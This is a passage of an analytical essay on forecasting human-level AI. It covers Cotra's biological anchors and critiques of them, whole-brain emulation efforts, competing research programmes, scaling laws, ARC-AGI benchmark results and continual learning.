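In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) estimates when a developer could afford the compute to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra first uses six biological anchors to estimate how much training compute this would take with the methods of 2020, and then estimates how quickly that amount would become affordable.

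The lifetime anchor is the simplest. A person takes about a billion seconds, or 32 years, to grow from a baby into a fully productive adult. If the brain does $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, that adds up to

$$10^{15}\times 10^{9}=10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

Cotra then multiplied this by about 1,000, to $10^{27}$ FLOP, because machines learn less efficiently than children. GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, was trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar, which plays the computer game StarCraft, had played for 10,000 lifetimes. Babies may also start with some knowledge built in by evolution, such as what a face looks like. Finally, Cotra reasoned that if so little computing were enough, some rich company would probably have built transformative AI already. She therefore ruled out anything below AlphaStar's $10^{23}$ FLOP and gave less probability to everything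 from there up to $10^{27}$, which raised the median to $10^{28}$.

The three neural-network anchors treat the brain as a guide to the size of the finished model, and use the behavior of existing networks to estimate the training it would need. The formula is

$$C=F\times H\times K P^{\alpha}.$$

$F$ is the computation the model does per subjective second, which is the time it takes the model to take in as much as a person does in one second. Cotra's central value is $10^{16}$ FLOP, ten times the estimate for the brain. $P$ is the number of parameters (the network's adjustable values), about $3\times 10^{14}$, which is slightly below the number of synapses in a brain. $KP^{\alpha}$ is the number of training examples a network of that size needs. With $\alpha$ around 0.8, this number grows slightly more slowly than the network.

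$H$ is the effective horizon, the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse. It may be a second for predicting the next word, but it could be years for learning to run a company, because the results take years to come in. Cotra called the horizon the biggest source of uncertainty and considered short, medium and long versions, with typical values of 32 seconds, about nine hours and one year. The medium version gives a median of $3\times 10^{34}$ FLOP. One example takes $10^{16}$ FLOP per second for about 32,000 seconds, or about $3\times 10^{20}$ FLOP, so the total is enough for roughly $10^{14}$ examples, or one for every three parameters.

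The genome anchor keeps the brain-sized computation and the long horizon but uses far fewer parameters, 750 million, one for each byte in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched through compact genomes rather than all possible brains. Cotra was skeptical because mouse genomes are about the same size as ours. By this reasoning, it should have cost only about $2 million to train a machine that picked up new games as a mouse-sized learner might, but nobody had made one.

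The evolution anchor is an estimate of the total computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons appeared, about $10^{16}$ seconds ago. Cotra assumes that the typical ancestor was a tiny worm doing 10,000 FLOP per second, and that $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any moment. Together they would have performed $10^{25}$ FLOP per second, or about $10^{41}$ FLOP over the whole period.

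| Anchor | Median training compute with 2020 methods (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | $10^{28}$ | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | $10^{31}$ | 20% |
| Genome | $3\times 10^{33}$ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | $3\times 10^{34}$ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | $10^{38}$ | 15% |
| Evolution | $10^{41}$ | 10% |
| More than any of these | – | 10% |

Cotra set the weights by judgment and says so in the report. The medians span thirteen orders of magnitude, so the biology alone hardly narrows the answer. The date comes mainly from the second half of the calculation.

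### From computing power to a date

Cotra expected the most expensive training run of 2025 to cost $1 billion, which would buy $4\times 10^{26}$ FLOP at about $4\times 10^{17}$ FLOP per dollar. From then on, spending would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's annual output. The price of computing would halve every two and a half years, and better methods would halve the amount of computing needed every two to three and a half years, depending on the anchor.

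For the medium-horizon anchor, the gap between $4\times 10^{26}$ and $3\times 10^{34}$ is about 26 doublings. Higher spending adds 0.5 doublings a year, cheaper chips 0.4, and better methods 0.5, for a total of 1.4. At that rate, the gap closes in about 19 years, so a developer could afford the run in about 2044. The more demanding anchors push the combined estimate later. According to Epoch AI's summary, the full model gives a 10% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2031 and a 50% chance by 2052, a median that Cotra rounded to 2050.

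Two years later, Cotra moved the median to about 2040, with a 15% chance by 2030 and 60% by 2050. She did so partly because she had a less demanding milestone in mind, AI that could automate AI research, and partly because she found short horizons more plausible after seeing how much models could do without being trained on long tasks.

Hadshar, in *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, shows how much the date depends on economic trends. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament on existential risk expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years and computing prices to halve every 4.1 years. With those figures and the same anchors, the median moves from 2050 to about 2090. They also expected the most expensive run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, but cost estimates for existing models passed that in 2023. They did better on methods, expecting the computing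 needed for an image-recognition task to halve every 1.6 years.

### Objections to the anchors

Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, attacked the whole approach in 2021, in an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and Open Philanthropy. He argues that the arrival of AGI depends on how much computing power is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing power is needed at a given level of knowledge. Graphs of chip performance cover only the first, and ignorance of either of the others is enough to ruin a forecast. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks AGI became possible when computers could draw 20 watts, because we know how differently brains and chips use energy. Yudkowsky thinks we would reject the comparison of computing power just as quickly if we understood how brains and chips use it.

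He also argues that an estimate based on the best method known today will usually be too high, because the computation needed to build a mind by the best known method falls as knowledge accumulates. In the dialogue, an imaginary forecaster from the 2000s takes the computation needed to rerun evolution as a best guess, just before researchers turn to gradient descent, which adjusts a network with far less computation. He expected that by 2050 researchers would have taken some route that Cotra's calculation didn't include.

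Cotra did account for better methods, by assuming a steady fall in the computing required. Yudkowsky thinks that a smooth curve can't represent a new idea, and that an adjustable rate with so little evidence behind it lets forecasters arrive at whatever date feels comfortable. He cites Platt's law, a joke rule that forecasts always put strong AI thirty years away, as Cotra's 2020 report did.

A related complaint, that computing power does not supply an algorithm, is true, and the Earth Simulator is a good example. The complaint is weaker against forecasts based on training compute than against Moravec's, because training is a search for the algorithm. Epoch AI notes that many of the designs behind modern AI are decades old and became competitive only when researchers could afford to run them at scale. The search still needs a suitable network and suitable data, which the anchors don't measure.

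To adjust for how machines compare with nature, Cotra drew on examples such as dialysis machines and kidneys, or solar panels and leaves. In a comment reproduced in *Open Thread 422* (2026), David Schneider-Joseph points out that most of these examples have little to do with the state of machine learning in 2020 and would have given a similar penalty twenty years earlier or later. The penalty therefore contained almost no information about the 2020 algorithms it was meant to describe.

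Holden Karnofsky, then a co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, made a more modest case for the anchors in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021). He argued that they can show some dates to be implausibly early or late without identifying the right one. This seems the best argument for the anchors, though it works better for ruling out late dates. If a trend would make it affordable this century to match all of evolution's computation, a forecaster who rules out human-level AI before 2100 needs a reason. Early dates are harder to rule out because Yudkowsky's point about methods that need less computation applies directly to them.

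### Which anchors training runs have passed

The raw lifetime figure of $10^{24}$ FLOP was the first to be exceeded. By 2022, Google's PaLM language model had used about $2.5\times 10^{24}$ in training. It could explain jokes and write simple programs, but it couldn't replace an adult with 32 years' experience in any field. xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs of 2025, took an estimated $5\times 10^{26}$, close to the $4\times 10^{26}$ that Cotra had expected to be affordable that year.

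The adjusted anchors assume 2020 methods, so they should be compared with effective compute. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Alexander, 2026), the forecast went wrong in its estimate of algorithmic progress. Cotra took the rate mainly from a study of image classifiers and lowered it to about 30% a year. The actual rate was about 200%, a tripling every year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computing needed for a given result halves every six to eight months. Progress in catching up with an existing model may be faster still. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computing needed to match a given level fell 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. Cotra had also capped the total gain under the lifetime and short-horizon anchors at a factor of 100 by the end of the century,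 which tripling every year would reach in just over four years.

Five years of tripling multiplies Grok 4's training compute by 243, to about $10^{29}$ FLOP in 2020 terms. That is ten times the adjusted lifetime anchor and a hundredth of the short-horizon one. By the figures Alexander uses, effective compute has been growing about 10.7-fold a year. If that growth has held up since, the largest runs would reach about $3\times 10^{30}$ FLOP at the end of 2026. They would pass the short-horizon median in 2027, the medium-horizon median around the end of 2030 and the evolution anchor in 2037. These dates assume that two trends continue, which they may well not. Alexander reports a similar result from John Crox, who put updated growth rates into a 2023 successor to Cotra's model and got AGI in 2030.

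The same anchors can give 2030, 2050 or 2090, depending on the trends assumed. Alexander takes the 2030 result as a partial vindication of Cotra's forecast, since correcting one or two numbers would have made it look prescient. Yudkowsky could equally say that the wrong number was the one measuring knowledge, which he had said nobody knew how to graph. Both seem right. Scaling up the old paradigm has worked so far, without the new one Yudkowsky expected, but he was right that the estimate would be too high and about why.

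The models' abilities are more surprising than the amount of computing used to train them. In 2020, Cotra noted that, under the framework, the models of the day were substantially less capable than mice and only somewhat more capable than bees. The models of 2026 write software, and the Mythos preview that METR tested in May could complete, with 80% reliability, tasks that take people three hours. Its effective training compute was probably below the short-horizon median, though Anthropic doesn't publish the figure.

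Alexander argues that this rules out the short-horizon anchor, since models have mastered tasks lasting seconds without bringing about AGI. He seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. METR measures the length of task a finished model can complete, while Cotra's horizon is how much experience a developer needs to judge a change during training. Developers trained these models mostly to predict the next fragment of text, where feedback is almost immediate, and the models can now handle tasks lasting hours, though longer exercises later in training also helped. This is evidence for the idea behind the short-horizon anchor, that skills learned over seconds carry over to longer work, even if the anchor's total turns out to be wrong.

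The models are also much smaller than the anchors suggest. DeepSeek-V3, an open model from December 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each fragment of text, a technique called mixture of experts that saves computing. Each fragment takes about $7\times 10^{10}$ FLOP. At ten fragments a second, faster than most people read, the model uses about $7\times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, less than a thousandth of Carlsmith's $10^{15}$. Yudkowsky had cited mixture of experts as the sort of idea that would invalidate brain-based estimates, though he doubted that it would lead anywhere. Cotra had thought the most plausible way for the lifetime anchor to prove right was a model running on $10^{11}$ or $10^{12}$ FLOP per second with a horizon of a few seconds, but considered this unlikely. Current models look a lot like that. None has yet had an effect comparable to the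 Industrial Revolution, so the anchor remains unproved, but Cotra's 5% now looks too low.

Cotra has kept revising her forecasts in the same direction. Early in 2026, by then at METR, she wrote that the software engineering forecasts she had made in January already felt much too conservative.

### Scan, interpret, simulate

Whole-brain emulation means copying a particular brain in software. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, set out the standard plan in *Whole Brain Emulation: A Roadmap* (2008). Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software would trace every neuron through the images, find its connections and estimate how each one behaves. A computer would then run the resulting model, connected to a simulated body and surroundings. If the copy were accurate enough, it would think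 as the original did, even if nobody understood how the brain produces thought.

Each stage rests on an assumption that could fail. Scanning assumes that preserved tissue still contains everything that matters. Sandberg and Bostrom thought scanning would need a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometers. A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, so one byte per scanned block comes to about $10^{21}$ bytes, or a billion terabytes. Interpretation assumes that researchers can infer a synapse's function, including its strength and the chemicals it uses, from its appearance. Simulation assumes that details below some level average out, so that nobody has to model individual molecules.

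No one knows what that level is, and the computing power required depends heavily on it. The roadmap estimates around $10^{18}$ FLOP per second for a network of simple spiking neurons, and around $10^{22}$ for one with detailed electrical behavior. Both are far above Carlsmith's $10^{15}$ because an emulator must copy the brain's machinery without knowing which parts could be left out. A supercomputer first reached $10^{18}$ on a standard test in 2022, so computing power is no longer the main obstacle to the simplest version.

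### The promise of a brain in ten years

Henry Markram, a neuroscientist at the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, made the most prominent forecast for simulating a brain. In a 2009 talk in Oxford, he said that building a human brain was possible and "we can do it within 10 years." His Blue Brain Project had started in 2005 with the rat cortex. In 2013 the European Union chose his proposal for a much larger Human Brain Project, with a planned budget of around €1 billion over a decade.

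Blue Brain's main result was a 2015 simulation of about 31,000 neurons and 37 million synapses in a third of a cubic millimeter of rat cortex. It reproduced some patterns of electrical activity that experimenters had seen in real tissue. The team had measured a sample of neurons and used statistical rules to fill in most of the connections, so the simulation didn't copy any particular rat's brain and left out whatever a rat would have learned.

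In 2014, soon after the larger project began, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its aims and management. After an outside review, its leaders gave up central control and shifted its focus mainly to shared tools. The project ended in 2023 after spending about €600 million. It had produced a detailed atlas of the human brain, brain-inspired computers and a research platform called EBRAINS, but not a simulated human brain. Blue Brain closed at the end of 2024.

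Markram's forecast failed for a different reason from Moravec's. Computers kept improving on schedule, but researchers had no complete map of even a mouse brain to run on them and knew little about which biological details they could ignore.

### Worms, flies and mice

A full map of an animal's neural connections, or connectome, isn't enough by itself to simulate the animal's behavior. Biologists published one for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986. Nearly forty years later, no simulation had yet reproduced everything the worm does, largely because the map doesn't give the strength of the connections, or even show reliably which ones excite a neuron and which inhibit it.

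Work on the fruit fly has gone better. In 2024, the FlyWire consortium published the connectome of an adult fly's brain, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. AI software traced the neurons, and people then did the equivalent of 33 years of full-time work correcting its mistakes. Philip Shiu and colleagues turned the map into a simulation using the same very simple model for every neuron, plus a prediction of which chemical each neuron releases. When they activated the simulated sugar-sensing neurons, the simulation correctly identified neurons that make a real fly extend its mouthparts to feed. So wiring and chemical type can predict a surprising amount about some reflexes. However, the simulation doesn't learn, and it leaves out hormones and most differences between individual neurons.

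Researchers have so far mapped only small pieces of the mouse brain. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimeter of visual cortex, with about 84,000 neurons and 500 million synapses, along with recordings of many of the same neurons while the mouse watched videos. The recordings let researchers test whether structure predicts behavior. Later that year a team led by the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated an entire mouse cortex, with nearly 10 million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer. Like Blue Brain, the team built its model from general data about mice. The work shows that the simulation stage can handle a whole mouse cortex, but the scanning stage is still at one cubic millimeter.

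The cost of mapping is the clearest measure of how far this approach has to go. The US government put roughly $100 million into the program that produced the cubic-millimeter map. At that rate, mapping a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimeters would cost $50 billion, and mapping a human brain would cost $120 trillion, more than the world produces in a year. That rate overstates the cost of future maps, because much of the money went into inventing the methods, and scanning and tracing are both getting cheaper. Even if the cost fell a thousandfold, the human map would cost $120 billion, and researchers would still have to work out how to turn it into a functioning mind.

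Much of that reduction would have to come from AI, which already traces the neurons and could take over the checking. An emulation project that depends on AI to replace thousands of skilled workers is more likely to come after human-level AI than to lead to it.

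## How many ideas are still missing?

Anyone who wants to build a mind rather than copy one has to decide which parts it needs. Researchers have published lists of these parts since the 1980s, some with schedules. Most people who expect human-level AI within a few years think that little or nothing on those lists is still missing.

### Writing knowledge down

Common sense was one early candidate for a missing idea. In 1984 the computer scientist Doug Lenat started Cyc, a project in Texas to write down the everyday knowledge that encyclopedias leave out because readers already have it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes Cyc as a store of facts and rules of thumb combined with an inference engine, a program that works out what follows from them. It shows the steps behind every conclusion, so a person can check the reasoning.

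Lenat expected to enter knowledge into Cyc by hand for about a decade, after which it would know enough to learn the rest by reading. In 1986 he estimated that this would take 250,000 rules and 350 person-years. By the time he died in 2023, Cyc had taken about 2,000 person-years of work and held some 30 million assertions, but it still couldn't educate itself. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed to outsiders.

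Language models then learned a great deal of common sense from text, which showed that hand-written knowledge like Cyc's was not a precondition for such learning. Lenat and Marcus object, perhaps rightly, that these models produce plausible answers rather than correct ones, and they propose combining the two approaches.

In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began the ten-year Fifth Generation project, a similar bet on logic, with special hardware to run it. The project aimed to build parallel computers that could perform up to a billion logical inferences a second, and to use them to converse, translate and give expert advice. The planners assumed that intelligence is largely fast inference over stored knowledge. Their engineers built parallel inference machines, but ordinary workstations improved so quickly that few people wanted the special machines, and the extra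 speed never produced fluent conversation. In 1992, after spending more than $400 million, the ministry offered the software for free.

### Assembling the parts

Other researchers thought no single ingredient would be enough and worked on cognitive architectures, designs that combine memory, reasoning, learning and other components in one system. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, drew up a shared map for this work after a 2009 workshop in Tennessee. They thought the greatest obstacle was the lack of a common framework for collaborating and comparing results.

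The map lists requirements for an architecture, including learning new tasks without reprogramming and learning continually while in use. It also lists 14 broad areas of human competence and a set of milestones: learning unfamiliar video games, getting through preschool, reading the grade-school curriculum, attending a high-school class and making coffee in a stranger's house. The goal is AI that could do most paid jobs. The map gives no dates. The milestones have no fixed order because researchers who start with logic would reach them in a different order from those who start with perception. As a rough yardstick, Adams and colleagues suggest that doing well on tasks covering half the competence areas would be very substantial progress, and that covering 90% would mean the goal was almost reached.

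A percentage like that means little unless the parts fit together. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that an architecture that meets some requirements may not extend to the others. They also warn that a bundle of narrow programs, with a switch to choose between them, could pass a long list of tests.

AI has since reached milestones on the map in an odd order. Language models pass school exams without first completing the preschool stage, and they can't attempt the coffee test without a body. In 2012 the map's makers worried that even Pong might be too hard as a first video game, but AI can now master unfamiliar, fairly simple games by experimenting with them.

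Ben Goertzel, one of the map's makers, started OpenCog in 2008 to build such an architecture. Several programs work on a shared network of knowledge. One program does probabilistic logic, another evolves small programs, and a third selects what to focus on. Goertzel hopes that when one method gets stuck, the others will help, which he calls cognitive synergy. In a 2006 talk, he said that a technological singularity, the point where machine intelligence far exceeds ours, could be ten years away "if we really, really try."

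Nothing of the kind had happened by 2016. Goertzel can fairly say that nobody funded the attempt on the scale he had in mind, so the forecast is almost impossible to judge. OpenCog also never showed that synergy brings a system anywhere near human ability, and that failure is easier to judge. Goertzel has since become more open to other methods. IFLScience's *Top Computer Scientist Thinks Super Intelligent AI Could Be Here By 2029* reports that he doesn't consider language models the path to AGI but thinks they could be a component of it, perhaps within OpenCog's successor, Hyperon.

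### Learning from experience

Richard Sutton helped found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. In 2022 he published *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* with Michael Bowling and Patrick Pilarski. They think the missing part is an agent that never stops learning. Their plan has twelve steps and covers five to ten years. It begins with learning continually from a stream of data, then adds prediction, control and planning. The eleventh step is Oak, a complete design in which the agent sets itself subtasks, learns skills for them and plans with those skills.

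Sutton has founded a company, Oak Lab, with his former student Khurram Javed. They rely on what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complicated than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent has learned is only an approximation that it must keep updating. In *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview by the investment firm Sequoia Capital, Sutton estimates that language models represent about a quarter of intelligence. The company aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning and runs on 20 watts, the power a brain uses.

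The Alberta Plan is risky because all its later steps depend on the early ones. If continual learning works only in small systems, the later designs will lack a method they need. The plan also makes little use of what people have already written, so its agents must discover for themselves much of what a language model learns from text.

*Welcome to the Era of Experience*, which Sutton wrote with David Silver in 2025, is easier to reconcile with current practice. It argues that developers are running out of useful human data in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that agents should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Its best example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more by trial and error. Mathematics is unusually suitable for this because a proof checker can verify a proof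 at once. Silver and Sutton are counting on the wider world to offer signals nearly as good, such as exam results or measurements of a patient's health. Silver, who led the AlphaGo project at DeepMind, left early in 2026 to found a company, Ineffable Intelligence, on the same idea. Other laboratories already use reinforcement learning wherever they can check answers automatically, so the disagreement is mostly about long, messy tasks whose results can't be checked quickly.

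### World models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning and for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks machines mainly lack a world model, which predicts what will happen next and what an action would change. His 2022 paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* proposes a design with six modules. A perception module perceives the current situation, and the world model predicts what each possible action would lead to. A cost module scores the predicted outcomes, and an actor module searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest cost. The other two are a short-term memory and a module that configures the rest for each task.

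LeCun's world model learns an abstract summary of each scene in a video and predicts the next summary. It doesn't predict every pixel, because most of the detail, such as how each leaf on a tree will move, is unpredictable and irrelevant. The design assumes that a machine can learn enough to plan in the world by watching it this way, but not from text alone.

The evidence so far is encouraging but limited. In 2025, Meta trained a model of this type, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video and then on 62 hours of data from robots. It could plan how a robot arm should pick up and move objects in laboratories it had never seen. Planning a week's work is much harder, and LeCun's paper left open how a machine should learn to plan at several levels of detail at once. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs, which raised about $1 billion in March 2026 to pursue world models. Although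 he is a prominent critic of language models, he guessed in 2024 that getting the whole design to work would take years and perhaps a decade.

LeCun's predictions about what text can't teach have been less reliable. In January 2022 he predicted that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. Language models were answering such questions correctly within about a year. He could reply that a correct answer doesn't prove that a system has a good model of the world, but that objection applies to every test for a missing ability.

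### The view that nothing basic is missing

On the scaling view, developers already have the methods they need. They train a large network to predict text, train it further by reinforcement learning on tasks, and let it reason for longer before it answers. To reach human-level AI, they would mainly need the money, chips and power to do more of all three.

The strongest evidence for this view is how regularly models improve. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained over 400 language models of different sizes and found that the average error in predicting the next fragment of text closely followed

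$$L=1.69+\frac{406}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{411}{D^{0.28}},$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of text fragments in training. No amount of scaling removes the 1.69. For their own best model, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion fragments, the other two terms add up to about 0.25. Making both the model and the training text ten times larger, which takes a hundred times the computing power, would halve that to 0.12.

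The formula predicts only an error rate, not which abilities come with it. The scaling view therefore depends on the assumptions that abilities will keep emerging as the error falls and the training tasks multiply, and that ordinary engineering can fill any remaining gaps.

Its record since 2020 is much better than those of the older roadmaps, but "present methods" have changed in that time. Developers added training on human feedback, and in 2024 they began using reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. People who said in 2020 that GPT-3 needed new ideas could cite these additions as support, but so could people who said it needed only scale and engineering. How many ideas are missing depends partly on how large an improvement has to be to count as one.

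### The argument that a breakthrough must come first

Many skeptics expect scaling to run out. Their argument usually has four premises:

1. Human-level AI needs a certain faculty, such as reasoning about unfamiliar problems, continual learning or a world model.
2. Language models lack it.
3. Scaling them up will not supply it.
4. Supplying it takes a new idea, and nobody can predict when that idea will come.

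From this they conclude that forecasts of human-level AI in the next few years are unfounded.

A machine might do a job without the faculty humans use for it, as calculators do arithmetic without number sense. So the fact that humans have a faculty does not establish premise 1, though people sometimes assume it does. Whether the premise holds also depends on the target. Almost any lasting gap in ability rules out HLMI, but an Automated Coder could lack some human faculties and still qualify.

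Most AI researchers seem to agree with the skeptics on premise 3. The evidence usually cited is a survey in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI, 2025). In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to yield AGI. The Decoder reports that 60% thought human-like reasoning would need at least half of the methods to be symbolic, meaning that they use explicit symbols and rules, as Cyc does. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, 475 people responded; 67% were academics and 19% worked for companies.

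The result is weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because a researcher who expected OpenAI to find the one missing idea within the year would have answered "unlikely," just like a colleague who expected AGI in 2150. Respondents may also have disagreed about whether "current approaches" included the reasoning models that had appeared months before. Most respondents were academics, which probably made the answers more skeptical.

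Even if all four premises hold, an unknown date is not the same as a distant one. Suppose that $k$ ideas are missing, that researchers find them one after another, and that suitable ideas turn up at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ a year. The chance of having them all within $t$ years is

$$P=1-e^{-\lambda t}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1}\frac{(\lambda t)^i}{i!}.$$

If researchers found one idea a decade on average, they would have an 86% chance of finding a single missing idea within twenty years, a 59% chance of finding two and a 32% chance of finding three. If research went twice as fast, the chance of finding three would rise to 76%. Nobody knows the true rate, and putting the ideas to use would take more time. Still, one or two missing ideas would lower the chance of human-level AI within two decades less than one might expect.

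It weakens a forecast for 2027 much more. At the same rate, the chance of finding even one missing idea by the end of that year is about 10%. The forecasts with the shortest timelines therefore hold only if no ideas are missing or AI finds new ones far faster than people have.

### A test built to show the gap

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, designed the ARC-AGI test in 2019 to measure what he thought such systems lacked. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle uses a different rule, so remembering old answers doesn't help. Chollet thought language models were a distraction from this kind of intelligence. In 2024 he accused OpenAI of setting back progress toward AGI by five to ten years (Afifi-Sabet, 2026, *Quote of the day by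 ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet*).

The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in March 2025. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) explains that between two and ten members of the public attempted each puzzle, and at least two of them solved it. The average tester scored about 60%, though people often shorten the result to "humans score 100%." OpenAI's o3, then one of the best reasoning models, scored 3% that May. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, argued that such failures on easy problems, together with slow or nonexistent progress on them, were strong evidence against very near-term AGI.

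Progress soon sped up. Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 37.6% by December 2025, according to ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests. IntuitionLabs gives 83.3% for GPT-5.4 Pro in March 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 95.8% in November 2026, according to ARC Prize results quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

ARC Prize had meanwhile launched a harder test, ARC-AGI-3, which puts the test-taker in small games without instructions, so it has to explore, work out the rules and guess the goal. People could solve all of the games, but the best models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026.

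| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | ARC-AGI-3, adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | o3 | 3% | – | – |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 37.6% | – | – |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 83.3% | – | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | – | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The two setups differ mainly in memory. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in the standard setup, the model keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and compresses long histories so that the model can continue. Across levels of reasoning effort, GPT-6 Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% in the adapted setup and between 17.5% and 62.7% in the standard one.

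Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, credits this surrounding software, or harness. That seems half right. Harnesses make a large difference, and not only for OpenAI. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* describes raising Claude Opus 5's score from 30.16% to 99.95% with different software. But software that stores a model's reasoning can't work out the rules of an unfamiliar game. The results suggest that the models could already reason well enough and were losing track of what they had learned. People also keep their memories between moves, so the adapted setup is arguably the fairer comparison with them, although ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage without such help.

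GPT-6 Astra also learned from little experience. In the adapted setup, it used fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games. Chollet said progress had been twice as fast as he anticipated and moved his AGI forecast earlier, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026).

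### What a passed test is evidence of

If o3's 3% was evidence that language models lacked a faculty, then 95.8% is evidence that their successors have it, or have something that does the same job on these puzzles. Skeptics can still reasonably ask how far the ability extends. ARC Prize keeps its test puzzles private, which stops developers from training on the answers but not from training on thousands of similar puzzles. The games in ARC-AGI-3 are also small and predictable, with fixed goals. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to learn any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and doesn't claim that Astra qualifies.

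Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of language models, had argued for years that AI needs symbolic models of the world. GPT-6 Astra seems to build them. While playing games, it invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans. When researchers let it run its own code in a maze game with guards, it wrote separate programs for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another to check its predictions against what happened. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls this "extraordinarily" vindicating, but says the key question is how robust the ability is.

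Marcus makes a good case that symbolic models are useful. But if Astra learned to build them in training, without a separate symbolic engine, that is evidence against the premise that this ability needs its own breakthrough. Outsiders can't check whether it did, because OpenAI hasn't published enough about how the system works, and the system may contain a new idea. This uncertainty matters less for forecasting than it seems to, because the gap on ARC-AGI-2 closed in eighteen months, whether through scaling or a discovery.

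Models that score well on puzzles can also have surprising weaknesses. Mowshowitz describes GPT-6.2 Astra as having very high intelligence and "very low wisdom," because it solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted. ARC puzzles don't measure this weakness, since each game has a fixed goal and an unambiguous score.

### Learning that lasts

Continual learning is now the best candidate for an ability that AI still lacks. An ordinary language model's parameters stop changing when training ends. The model can learn within a conversation, but it keeps nothing afterward unless it or its software stores a record. Written records work well for facts and plans, as the ARC results show, but less well for skills. After six months at a magazine, for example, an editor has absorbed hundreds of small preferences that she could never write down in full.

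Continually updating a network's parameters causes both catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old, and loss of plasticity, in which the network gradually becomes worse at learning anything new. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues demonstrated loss of plasticity by giving an image classifier thousands of small tasks in a row. Its accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about what a much simpler linear model achieves. Their remedy, continual backpropagation, preserved the network's ability to learn by repeatedly resetting a few of its least-used units.

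In the Sequoia Capital interview, Sutton says that catastrophic forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind this method. His claim goes further than the experiment, which used small networks and dealt mainly with plasticity. Work on language models has made some progress but hasn't removed the problem. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own study material and train on it. The model correctly answered 47% of questions about passages it could no longer see, compared with 33.5% after training on the passages themselves. But as the updates accumulated, it forgot earlier ones.

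People who take this gap seriously disagree about how long it will last. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2025 that AI's inability to keep learning on the job was the main reason it couldn't yet replace office workers, but he guessed that it would do so as well as people by 2032.

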